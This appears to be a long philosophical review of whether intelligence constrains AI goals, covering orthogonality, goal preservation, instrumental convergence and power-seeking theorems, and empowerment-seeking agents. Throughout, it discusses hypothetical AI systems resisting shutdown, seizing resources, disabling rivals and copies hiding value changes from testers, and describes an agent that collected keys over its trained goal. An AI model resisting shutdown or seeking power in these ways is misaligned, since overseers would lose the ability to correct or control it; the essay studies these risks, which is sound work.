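Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for AI as a threat to humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their account, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including reflecting on ethics and on their own goals. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They argue that a machine with general intelligence would think about its goals and drop a terrible one.

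Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it realising that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They argue that a machine able to work out all of that should also be able to see that killing everyone is bad and that it ought to reconsider its goal.

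Häggström replies that the machine can consider these thoughts but may not accept them. More intelligence also makes a mind better at rejecting false ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means leading to fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means causing more suffering than pleasure, the machine may well agree that killing everyone is bad and go ahead anyway, because it cares about Go. Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there are moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and follow.

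Müller and Cannon are right that a being that outdoes people at everything must also outdo them at moral reasoning. But a being could be dangerous without better moral reasoning, because defeating human attempts to control it takes only skill at achieving goals. Both premises can therefore be about instrumental intelligence.

Häggström is less convincing when he suggests that all intelligence may be instrumental, and that people may search for the meaning of life because they are confused about what they want. Someone deciding whether to become a nurse or a violinist may have no hidden final goal that would settle the matter, and may form one partly by thinking about the choice. Häggström acknowledges that people might not have final goals at all. The argument for goal protection applies better to machines with clear goals than to minds like ours.

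### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky illustrated goal protection with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that if he takes it he will probably kill someone, and he doesn't want anyone to die, so he refuses.

Nick Land thinks this story leaves out the hard case, because Gandhi knows exactly how the pill would change him. In a blog post called "Will-to-Think", Land imagines a different pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also transform his values. Gandhi can't predict how, because he would need the extra intelligence to follow the reasoning. Land sees refusing the pill as a preference for not thinking. He also considers refusal self-defeating, because if Gandhi gives reasons for it, he is relying on thought to argue that something else should come before thought. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the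 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (previously the Singularity Institute), summarises the argument in *book review xenosystems*. According to her, Land describes the alternative to the will to think as intentional stupidity, and expects it to lose in a fight.

But Gandhi can think carefully and refuse the pill without contradicting himself. Suppose the pill would double the good he does, from 1 unit to 2, but has a probability p of reversing his values, so that he does 2 units of harm instead. On average, taking it would produce 2(1 − p) − 2p, or 2 − 4p, units of good, which is more than 1 only if p is below a quarter. Gandhi should take the pill if the risk is 10 percent and refuse it if the risk is 50 percent. In both cases he values thinking equally, as a way to do good. Only someone who already valued intelligence above everything else would have to take the pill regardless of the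 risk.

Gandhi also has more than two options. He could study, find good advisers, or look for a different pill that is less likely to alter his values. He could spend a few years considering which changes to them he would welcome and which he would regard as damage. A machine could try the change on a copy of itself in a secure setting, though a clever copy might hide how it had changed. Each of these options would make the agent more intelligent without requiring it to accept every possible change of values at once.

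Land could answer that the cautious agent will fall behind a rival who swallows the pill immediately. That might happen, and it would be a good reason to worry about races between AI developers. But the rival's victory would show only that it was stronger, since a fast and reckless mind can beat a careful one without having better values. Gandhi might also have a reason to accept some risk, because he may suspect that some of his moral beliefs are wrong and hope that a wiser version of himself would correct them. A paperclip machine with no doubts about its goal would not have this reason.

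### When the world turns out to be different

Taylor defends a position between Bostrom's and Land's, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She thinks values tend to change as a mind becomes more intelligent, but that intelligence doesn't determine what they become. The name refers to a graph of intelligence and goals, on which an oblique line is neither at right angles to the intelligence axis nor on the exact diagonal. Even ordinary learning can change values, because an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that stay fixed.

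One reason is that learning can change what a goal means. In the late eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things into cold ones and which nobody could create or destroy. Suppose they had built an intelligent machine whose final goal was to store as much caloric as possible. After years of research, the machine discovers that caloric doesn't exist. Heat is the motion of tiny particles, and rubbing two objects together makes more of it.

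The machine now has to decide what to do about its goal. It could try to store as much heat energy as possible, and so prefer a large lukewarm lake to a white-hot needle. It could aim for the highest possible temperature, and so prefer the needle. It could also conclude that its goal was a mistake and stop. The original goal doesn't determine which of these it does, because its designers never imagined that they might be wrong about heat. What it does will depend on details of its construction that nobody thought of as values.

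This is a problem for the idea that a goal can stay unchanged while the rest of a mind improves. In *book review xenosystems*, Taylor argues that human values, too, only apply to the actual universe once people have developed and modified them through thinking. She therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it. But Armstrong's narrower claim still holds, since a highly intelligent machine that wants to heat lakes is just as possible as one that wants to collect caloric. Some goals also need less translation than others. A machine could learn that steel consists of atoms and still recognise a paperclip, although it might have to decide whether one too small to hold paper counts.

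The example also gives little support to Land. Two caloric machines with slightly different designs could start with the same goal and end up with different ones, and none of their options resembles growth or freedom. A more general pressure does push minds in a shared direction, toward consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with her original drink and three fewer pennies. A more intelligent agent would probably notice this and change at least one preference. But a machine that wants only paperclips can be perfectly consistent, so this pressure affects the structure of a mind's values much more than their content.

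Häggström, developing a suggestion from Armstrong, compares a machine's changing goal to a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path can end almost anywhere. If every intelligent mind discovers and follows the same moral truth, all the paths end at one point. He adds that there could also be several end points, or none. If there are several, designers would need to find out which are good and start the machine with a goal that leads to one of those. This fits Taylor's view well, because learning would change the machine's goal but its starting point would still matter.

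### Whether competition favours intelligence as an end

Land goes further than Taylor. He thinks that as minds become more intelligent, their values converge on intelligence itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 blog post, gives a fuller version of the argument. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it argues that a goal like maximising paperclips would be unlikely to last through realistic training, self-modification and competition, and that minds which aim at intelligence would replace the others.

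The argument begins with the disadvantages of a narrow goal. A machine that values only paperclips has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact each time its understanding of physics changes. It must go on valuing only paperclips even after it learns that this goal was an accident of its training. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that seek power and intelligence directly don't have these disadvantages, and the author expects them to win a long contest.

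Diverting a small share of resources from growth can matter a great deal if the contest is long enough. Suppose two machines can each double their resources every year by investing everything in better chips, factories and research. The first does so, while the second spends 1 percent on paperclips each year before investing the rest, so its resources grow by a factor of only 1.98. After a hundred years the first machine will have about 2.7 times as much as the second, and after a thousand years about 23,000 times as much.

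But an intelligent paperclip machine can do this calculation too. It would invest exactly as its rival did until the contest was over, and only then make paperclips. Storing the definition of a paperclip in the meantime would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. The author replies to this objection that what matters is whether a machine's motives would survive reflection, changes in its understanding and unforeseen events. That may be true, but the author still needs to argue that a love of intelligence would survive these better. "Intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip", so a machine devoted to it would also have to keep reinterpreting its goal.

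Valuing intelligence for its own sake could even be a disadvantage. If a rival is about to attack, the best use of resources may be to build a wall, but a machine that values intelligence might buy another chip or work on an interesting theorem instead. It could postpone learning until it was safe, but the paperclip machine could also postpone making paperclips. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't favor either of two agents that always act alike.

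The author's best evidence that means can turn into ends comes from animals. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for having descendants, yet people want sweet food, friends and answers to questions, often with no thought of descendants. One explanation is that our ancestors couldn't work out which foods or discoveries would help them reproduce. A child who enjoys exploring will learn things that turn out to be useful twenty years later, which no child could have planned. Selection would therefore tend to turn means into ends in creatures that can't calculate the benefits.

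But this reason gets weaker as minds become more intelligent. A machine that can accurately predict when learning will pay off has less need to enjoy learning. The reason could still apply among superintelligences if their rivals were so intelligent that none of them could predict what knowledge would be useful. Selection might then favour curiosity as a final goal, probably along with several others, such as a wish to survive. This somewhat supports the post's conclusion, but is far from showing that intelligence would be the only goal left.

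The post also describes what people have done with their inherited drives. The urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the oldest light in the universe, and the desire for status has led to rockets, Antarctic expeditions and people ruining their lives over chess. These are good examples of goals becoming broader and more abstract as minds become more capable. They also show how differently such goals can develop, since the explorer and the chess player want different things.

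In the comments, a reader objects that ants do very well without much intelligence. If software agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt useful tricks from one another, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones. The author answers that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is probably right about ants, but programs could adapt much faster than ants do.

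The author describes the possibility of a single dominant agent as the strongest objection. A machine with a stupid goal, such as making paperclips, might only need to win once. If it disabled all its rivals, none would be left to exploit the goal's disadvantages. The author replies that such a machine would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants, so it could never stop being intelligent. This is true, but the machine would have these abilities because they protect its paperclips. Selection could start again only if some of its copies began to differ from the original and compete with it. A careful machine might prevent that by having the copies check one another, though it would have to keep this up over enormous distances and stretches of time.

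The author also doubts that a machine clever enough to take over the world could fail to notice that its goal was an accident of training, and calls this combination "Godlike means, buglike ends". But noticing where a goal came from doesn't have to weaken it. Most parents who learn that evolution made them love their children still love them just as much.

The post says its author would become less confident if self-modifying systems protected arbitrary goals without drifting toward keeping more options open, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. A fair test of the claim about ends would also have to let the narrow agents invest in intelligence whenever it helped them. Otherwise, the test would show only that intelligence is useful.

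### Minds that need many values

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen rejects both sides of this argument. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that an intelligent mind can't function without built-in values, because it needs them to decide what to think about. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words could give 10²⁰⁰⁰ different 500-word answers. No computer could check them all. Researchers call this the frame problem, and it is much worse in the world outside chess.

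Animals avoid the problem because they hardly notice most of what is irrelevant to them. According to Heylighen, evolution gave them a huge number of "vicarious selectors", which reject bad choices before they can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These selectors often conflict, and he thinks the conflicts are useful. When an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, its fear may override its hunger and make it run. If hunger were its only value, it would keep going and might die.

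He thinks a paperclip maximiser would have no such help. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of threats, including rust, termites, lightning, burrowing rodents and software bugs. Replacing wood with metal would deal with the termites but increase the risk of rust, and replacing metal with concrete would create other problems. Heylighen concludes that a mind obsessed with one goal could succeed only in a very small niche, so he rejects the orthogonality thesis. He also rejects Bostrom's claim that almost all intelligent agents would seek power and resources, because he thinks it assumes that one goal can control everything a flexible mind does.

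His numbers do rule out a machine that checks every possibility, but a capable machine doesn't need to. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of its games. It learned which moves were promising and ignored nearly all the others, and everything it learned served the single goal of winning. Heylighen can reply that chess is a small, closed world, and that what a program learns there doesn't carry over to running a factory. That is a reasonable doubt about how far such learning can go, but it's much weaker than his claim that the goal makes the search physically impossible.

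A paperclip machine also doesn't have to remove every obstacle. Mining companies make large profits without listing everything that could go wrong, and they deal with most problems as they come up.

Heylighen's account of evolution suggests a better argument for his view. Natural selection favors only traits that help organisms leave descendants, but it produced creatures with many separate and partly conflicting desires. Similarly, a machine trained to produce paperclips might come to care about many things that usually led to paperclips during its training, such as tidy warehouses and cheap steel. It might then keep tidying warehouses even when this reduced the number of paperclips. If all capable minds turn out like this, machines with a single simple goal could be rare or even impossible.

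But a mind with many conflicting values doesn't have to have good values, or ours. Street's intelligent lions could have thousands of conflicting values and still approve of killing a rival's offspring. Armstrong's version of the thesis covers any goal that isn't too complicated to use, which includes messy collections of values like theirs. If Heylighen is right, highly intelligent minds can't have the simplest goals, but they could still have an enormous variety of others.

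His main example of values and knowledge developing together is the language model, which learns both from the same human writing. If its values resemble ours, that training is enough to explain why.

Heylighen doesn't describe anything that would lead minds toward a single final goal either. He thinks a variety of competing values keeps a mind adaptable, and that even a superintelligence would need it. Living things share a basic drive to survive, grow and reproduce, which he attributes to natural selection and to the fact that an organism dies if it stops maintaining itself. He argues that present AI systems have no such drive because people choose them for their usefulness and supply their electricity. He thinks this could change if people allow AI agents to copy themselves independently, because selection might then favour agents that compete with humans for energy.

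## What mathematics shows about shared means

Minds with different final goals may still want many of the same things as means to those goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made an early case for this in *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers take precautions, he argued, it will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued more simply that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on.

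Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", and expected them to appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He thought these systems would improve themselves and protect their goals from change, their measures of success from corruption, and themselves from harm. He also expected them to try to acquire resources. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), most goals require matter and computing power, and having more of them usually allows a better result.

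Bostrom, who calls this convergence of means "instrumental convergence", gives a similar list: survival, keeping one's final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He also describes exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy if another will carry on with the same goal. An agent may also give up intelligence it no longer needs. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

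A machine with a modest goal can still have reason to keep using resources. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. The example depends on there being no downside, since even a small penalty for using resources would eventually outweigh the value of another check.

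Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the claim about keeping one's goals in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational about means. For example, a machine that stops caring about paperclips at noon doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has in the afternoon. That seems right, but if at eleven the machine deliberately starts a program that it knows will change its goal at noon, it chooses to have fewer paperclips while it still wants more. The objection is therefore more convincing for goals that lapse than for changes the agent plans.

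### Counting the goals that favour a choice

A critic could suspect Omohundro and Bostrom of choosing examples that suit their case. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; final version 2021) looked for a proof instead in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

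They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To calculate the power of a state, they work out how much reward an optimal agent could get from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average. In symbols,

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to reward at each step relative to the step before, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The fraction at the front converts a total over time into an average per step.

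Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a room where it can choose B, C or D. Whichever outcome it reaches will last forever. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals might treat the values of the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same distribution. If we ignore ties, each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the second door has a three in four chance of being the better choice.

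If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power behind the first door is 1/2. The power behind the second is 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws. If the second door had 99 outcomes behind it, it would be the better choice 99 percent of the time.

The argument also works without random draws. We can assign the values 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of these, A gets the 10 and the first door is best. If we swap A's value with B's, C's or D's in any of the six, the second door becomes best. So for each assignment in which the first door is best, there are three in which the second is best.

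We can make these swaps because the room behind the second door contains a copy of the permanent outcome behind the first. Turner and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to prove that, where such a copy exists, at least as many assignments favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that in a small environment with one way to shut down and three other places to stay forever, at least three-quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown, as in the door example.

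The video game Pac-Man has the same structure on a larger scale. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different situations. For an agent that maximises its average reward in the long run, most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best to die immediately.

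### How the result can weaken or reverse

An optimal agent knows what all its actions lead to, but real agents don't. Turner and colleagues point out that some way of choosing a lottery ticket would make you win, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. If C and D are behind combination locks and the agent doesn't know the codes, the second door gives it only B, so each door is best half the time. Learning the codes would increase the agent's power in practice, so knowledge is useful for much the same reason as extra doors.

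A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to behaviour agents learn. But Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

The agent also has to care about the future. If each door opens onto a hallway, an agent that cares only about the next moment will compare the two hallways and ignore what lies beyond them, so it is equally likely to prefer either door.

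The result depends most on the assumption that rewards are spread evenly over the outcomes. Suppose B, C and D differ only in their wallpaper, and the agent doesn't care about wallpaper. The three then always have the same value, so the second door is best only half the time.

The result can reverse. Let B, C and D again have independent values between 0 and 1, but let A's value fall anywhere between 0 and 2, perhaps because the designers rewarded the agent for reaching A during training. Half the time, A is worth more than 1 and the first door is best. In the other half, the second door is best three times out of four, which makes it best in only 37.5 percent of all cases.

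The theorem about swapping values remains true, but training has made some assignments more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but worry that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives an example similar to the wallpaper. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

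Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case we could make dangerous machines harmless by telling them about it. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then the number of states is little help in predicting what an agent will choose, including whether it will let us shut it down. The second answer seems right, so we need to know which differences between outcomes an agent cares about before we count states.

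Even when values are spread evenly, the action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet going north is optimal only a third of the time. A traveller might similarly choose between a local station with direct trains to two towns and a distant junction with trains to those two and a third. The junction offers more destinations, but it is a detour for anyone who doesn't want to go to the third town.

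### Whether we can rank choices by power

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supports a shorter list of shared means than Bostrom's. He uses decision theory to study an agent whose desires are random, and finds that it tends to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep its options open.

The first tendency could arise because someone who can go to Rome, go to Oslo, or let a coin decide between them will be happy to toss the coin only if she likes both cities equally. But Gallow doesn't think we should give better than even odds that such an agent's choices will promote its survival, intelligence, better technology or the acquisition of resources. A defender of Bostrom could fairly reply that money looks useful only in a model that includes what money can buy, but then the case for resources depends on facts about the world as well as on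 rationality.

Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make the claim trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is bound to be useful. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to avoid this by defining power without mentioning the agent's own ends. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that we have no reason to expect it to value any particular outcome more than another.

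Suppose one choice leaves open every possibility that another does, and adds more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to make the first choice. If that choice widens the possibilities in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to make it, and would accept at least a small risk to do so.

This supports part of Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, and a surviving one could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so survival keeps at least as many outcomes possible. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney is less sure about resources, since it's an idealisation to say that money or energy helps with every possible goal.

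Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and the alternatives are often impossible to rank. Suppose a travel agency will send you to one of four cities at random. It offers either to cross one city off the list, giving each of the others a one-in-three chance, or to raise the chance of your favourite to one in two, leaving one in six for each of the rest.

Someone who would be happy in any city but one should cross that city off. This guarantees that she will be happy, while choosing a favourite would leave a one-in-six chance that she isn't. Someone who would be happy in only one city should choose it as her favourite, because that gives her a one-in-two chance of being happy instead of one in three. No ranking of the two offers by power would predict both people's choices. Tarsney proves more generally that, without more information about agents' goals, no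 complete ranking of choices by power predicts which ones they are more likely to make.

He thinks the theory predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to make almost anything happen. Most agents would find such power attractive unless they already expected an excellent outcome or trying to get it had very serious drawbacks. The theory predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and seeking power can mean giving up a quiet private life.

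### What would help and what an agent will do

An agent may not pursue something even when it would help the agent achieve its goals. Thorstad calls the claim that it would help "Goal Realization" and the claim that the agent would pursue it "Goal Pursuit", and thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence often move too quickly from the first to the second. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

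On the first claim, Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. Taking the bus, for example, promotes arriving on time compared with staying at home, but perhaps not compared with taking a taxi.

Thorstad then distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that wants power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people in them.

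Thorstad also doubts that swapping values around tells us much about a real agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these numbers, he would rob her. If we added blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most ways of rearranging the four numbers would make him a criminal. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't set his values at random. Thorstad made a version of this argument in an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, to which Tarsney partly responds.

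How much this matters depends on what else the agent values. A machine that cares only about paperclips will try to take over a power station if doing so would produce more paperclips on balance. A mind with many values may hold back because taking over the station conflicts with some of them, and Heylighen thinks every flexible mind has many values.

Thorstad expects a superintelligent machine to learn enough restraint even from imperfect training. He may be right, but Turner and colleagues' theorems can't confirm or refute this, because they don't model how an agent acquires its values. Tarsney agrees that future machines might dislike seeking power, but adds that if we know nothing about a machine's values, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

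### What follows for growth and freedom

In the door example, three agents out of four choose the second door, but none of them needs to value having a choice. An agent whose favourite outcome is C will go in and take C, and would be no worse off if B and D disappeared. The averages in the theorem reflect an observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants, which the agent itself may not share.

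An agent has a better reason to keep its options open if it doesn't yet know which outcome it will prefer. Suppose the values of all four outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent learns them only after it goes through a door. It can expect 1/2 from the first door, which leads only to A, and 3/4 from the second, which lets it choose among the other three. It would therefore give up as much as 1/4 to have the choice. If it knew in advance that A was the best, it would give up nothing, because it values the choice only as a means to a better outcome.

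The same is true of growth. Better cognition and technology help with so many goals that we should expect many agents to seek them. An agent with an endless task could keep growing for a very long time, but only for the sake of that task.

These results give even less reason to expect minds to value the freedom of others. Tarsney imagines people ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each could have any toppings just by suggesting them. Each person has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But if people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't stop her.

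Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient, optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power would disempower anyone else.

A machine could have a selfish reason to leave people some freedom. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. But this reason, like Goertzel's instrumental reason for kindness, would last only while people were useful to the machine. The mathematics does not show that a machine that wants options for itself would also adopt Goertzel's further goal of helping every system grow.

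Goals might converge if agents that seek options for long enough come to value them for their own sake. The theorems are not evidence that this happens, because the agents in them keep the same final goals throughout. Agents built to seek options are not evidence either, since they had that goal from the start. Better evidence would be agents with different goals and training that all kept pursuing the same means after it had stopped being useful.

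Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which a means did become something like an end. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys as well as open chests. When they put it in environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a more capable system with broader training would make this mistake. Even if such systems did, they might not come to value the same things. This agent collected keys because they had been useful in training, and it would presumably have collected coins if coins had opened the chests.

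## Artificial agents built to seek options, novelty or knowledge

Some researchers build agents whose final goal is to have many options, encounter new things or learn as much as possible, then watch what the agents do. Since the researchers choose the goal, these experiments can't show that intelligence leads to it, but they do show how a mind with such a goal might behave, which matters to anyone who hopes that minds will converge on one.

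### Counting an agent's options

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare this to preferring wealth to poverty and freedom to prison, and suggest that what these preferences share is a wish to be prepared. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, puts a number on preparedness. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. In symbols,

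empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

A is the action and S is what the agent observes afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S when the action is unknown, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. In the open it can reach 5 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving 3 squares, or about 1.58 bits. With two moves, the agent can reach 13 squares from the open and 6 from the corner, or about 3.70 and 2.58 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore leave the corner.

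An option adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent controls the result and can perceive it. An agent on ice that slides it in a random direction, whatever it does, has zero empowerment, even though it might end up on any of five squares. Standing near a box it can push increases an agent's empowerment, but only if the agent can sense the box.

Empowerment also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent that plans 100 moves ahead can get from any square to any other, so every square has the same empowerment and the agent has no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A superintelligence that could already bring about any situation it could perceive would have the same problem, because wanting more options would no longer give it a reason to choose one action over another.

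Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, which may not be what it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the maximisation as a way to score a situation, not as a prediction of behaviour. For example, someone seeking a high score might rent a flat above a railway station for the travel options it gives them, but never take a train. Salge and colleagues say that an agent can be perfectly satisfied while knowing little about its surroundings, as long as its empowerment is high. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable measure of freedom but a poor measure of growth.

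They also suggest that animals evolved to behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, though they say nobody has yet made a conclusive case for this. Even if this is true, the cause would be natural selection, and an animal could behave this way without valuing options for their own sake.

### Keeping many futures open

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a similar idea in terms of physics. They measured the variety of the paths a system could follow from its present state within a fixed time. They added a "causal entropic force" to their simulations, which pushes the system in whichever direction increases that variety fastest.

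Two simulations produced purposeful-looking behavior that nobody had programmed. In one, a cart moved back and forth to keep a pole balanced on top of it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the cart did this because an upright pole leaves the most choices open. In the other, a large disc representing an animal used a smaller disc, representing a tool, to free a third disc from a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter.

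But the designers chose which objects could move, which differences between paths counted and how far ahead to look. If the time limit had been too short for the tool to reach the trapped disc, freeing it would not have added any paths, and the force would not have favoured using the tool.

Smaller modelling choices also matter. *Comment* (2013), a reply to Wissner-Gross and Freer, argues that their proposed force is zero if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere and time passes in steps, because every starting point then has the same variety of paths. For example, a particle that steps left or right at random in an endless corridor has 8 equally likely paths over three steps, or 3 bits, wherever it starts.

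If a particle next to a wall must always step away from it, the variety of three-step paths from there falls to 1.5 bits, so the force pushes the particle away from the wall. If a particle that hits the wall instead stays in place for one step, the variety returns to 3 bits and the force disappears. Whether the particle appears to seek open space therefore depends on the rule for hitting the wall, which few people would think of as a goal. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, also calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

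Here the programmers added the force, so anyone who thinks that the universe itself favours open futures would need to show that the force follows from known physics. Salge and colleagues mention one possible route, a proposed principle that physical systems produce entropy as fast as they can, but they add that attempts to derive it from thermodynamics had failed.

### Agents that use their options

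An agent can also value using its options as well as having them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, a paper they revised in 2024, built agents on what they call the maximum occupancy principle. At each step, the agent earns

α × H(action) + β × H(next state | action)

The first term rewards the agent for unpredictable actions, and the second for acting where the results are unpredictable. The weights α and β set how much each term matters. If α is 1, an agent that chooses among five actions with equal probability gets 2.32 bits from the first term, and one that always does the same thing gets nothing from it. A dead agent has only one "action" forever, so it never gets any reward again. These agents therefore avoid death and look for food, but only to keep moving. *Intrinsic motivation as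 constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out that this reverses the usual account, in which animals evolved curiosity because it helped them get rewards.

In one experiment, agents lived in four connected rooms with a little food in a corner of each, and lost energy with every step. The maximum-occupancy agent stored up energy and travelled through all four rooms. When it ran low on energy, it stopped acting randomly and went straight to the food. An agent that valued only food spent most of its time near one food source, and one that moved at random starved before it had explored much.

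In another experiment, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to eat. It often lured the cat into chasing it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent that valued only staying alive went clockwise about 90 percent of the time. When controlling a cart with a pole on it, the maximum-occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any instructions.

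Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested agents that maximise empowerment. In a room with food, the agents moved back and forth between the middle of the room and the food. On the cart, they kept the pole nearly upright. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas (2026) extended maximum occupancy to agents that can't see everything around them, and found that they switched between looking for food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

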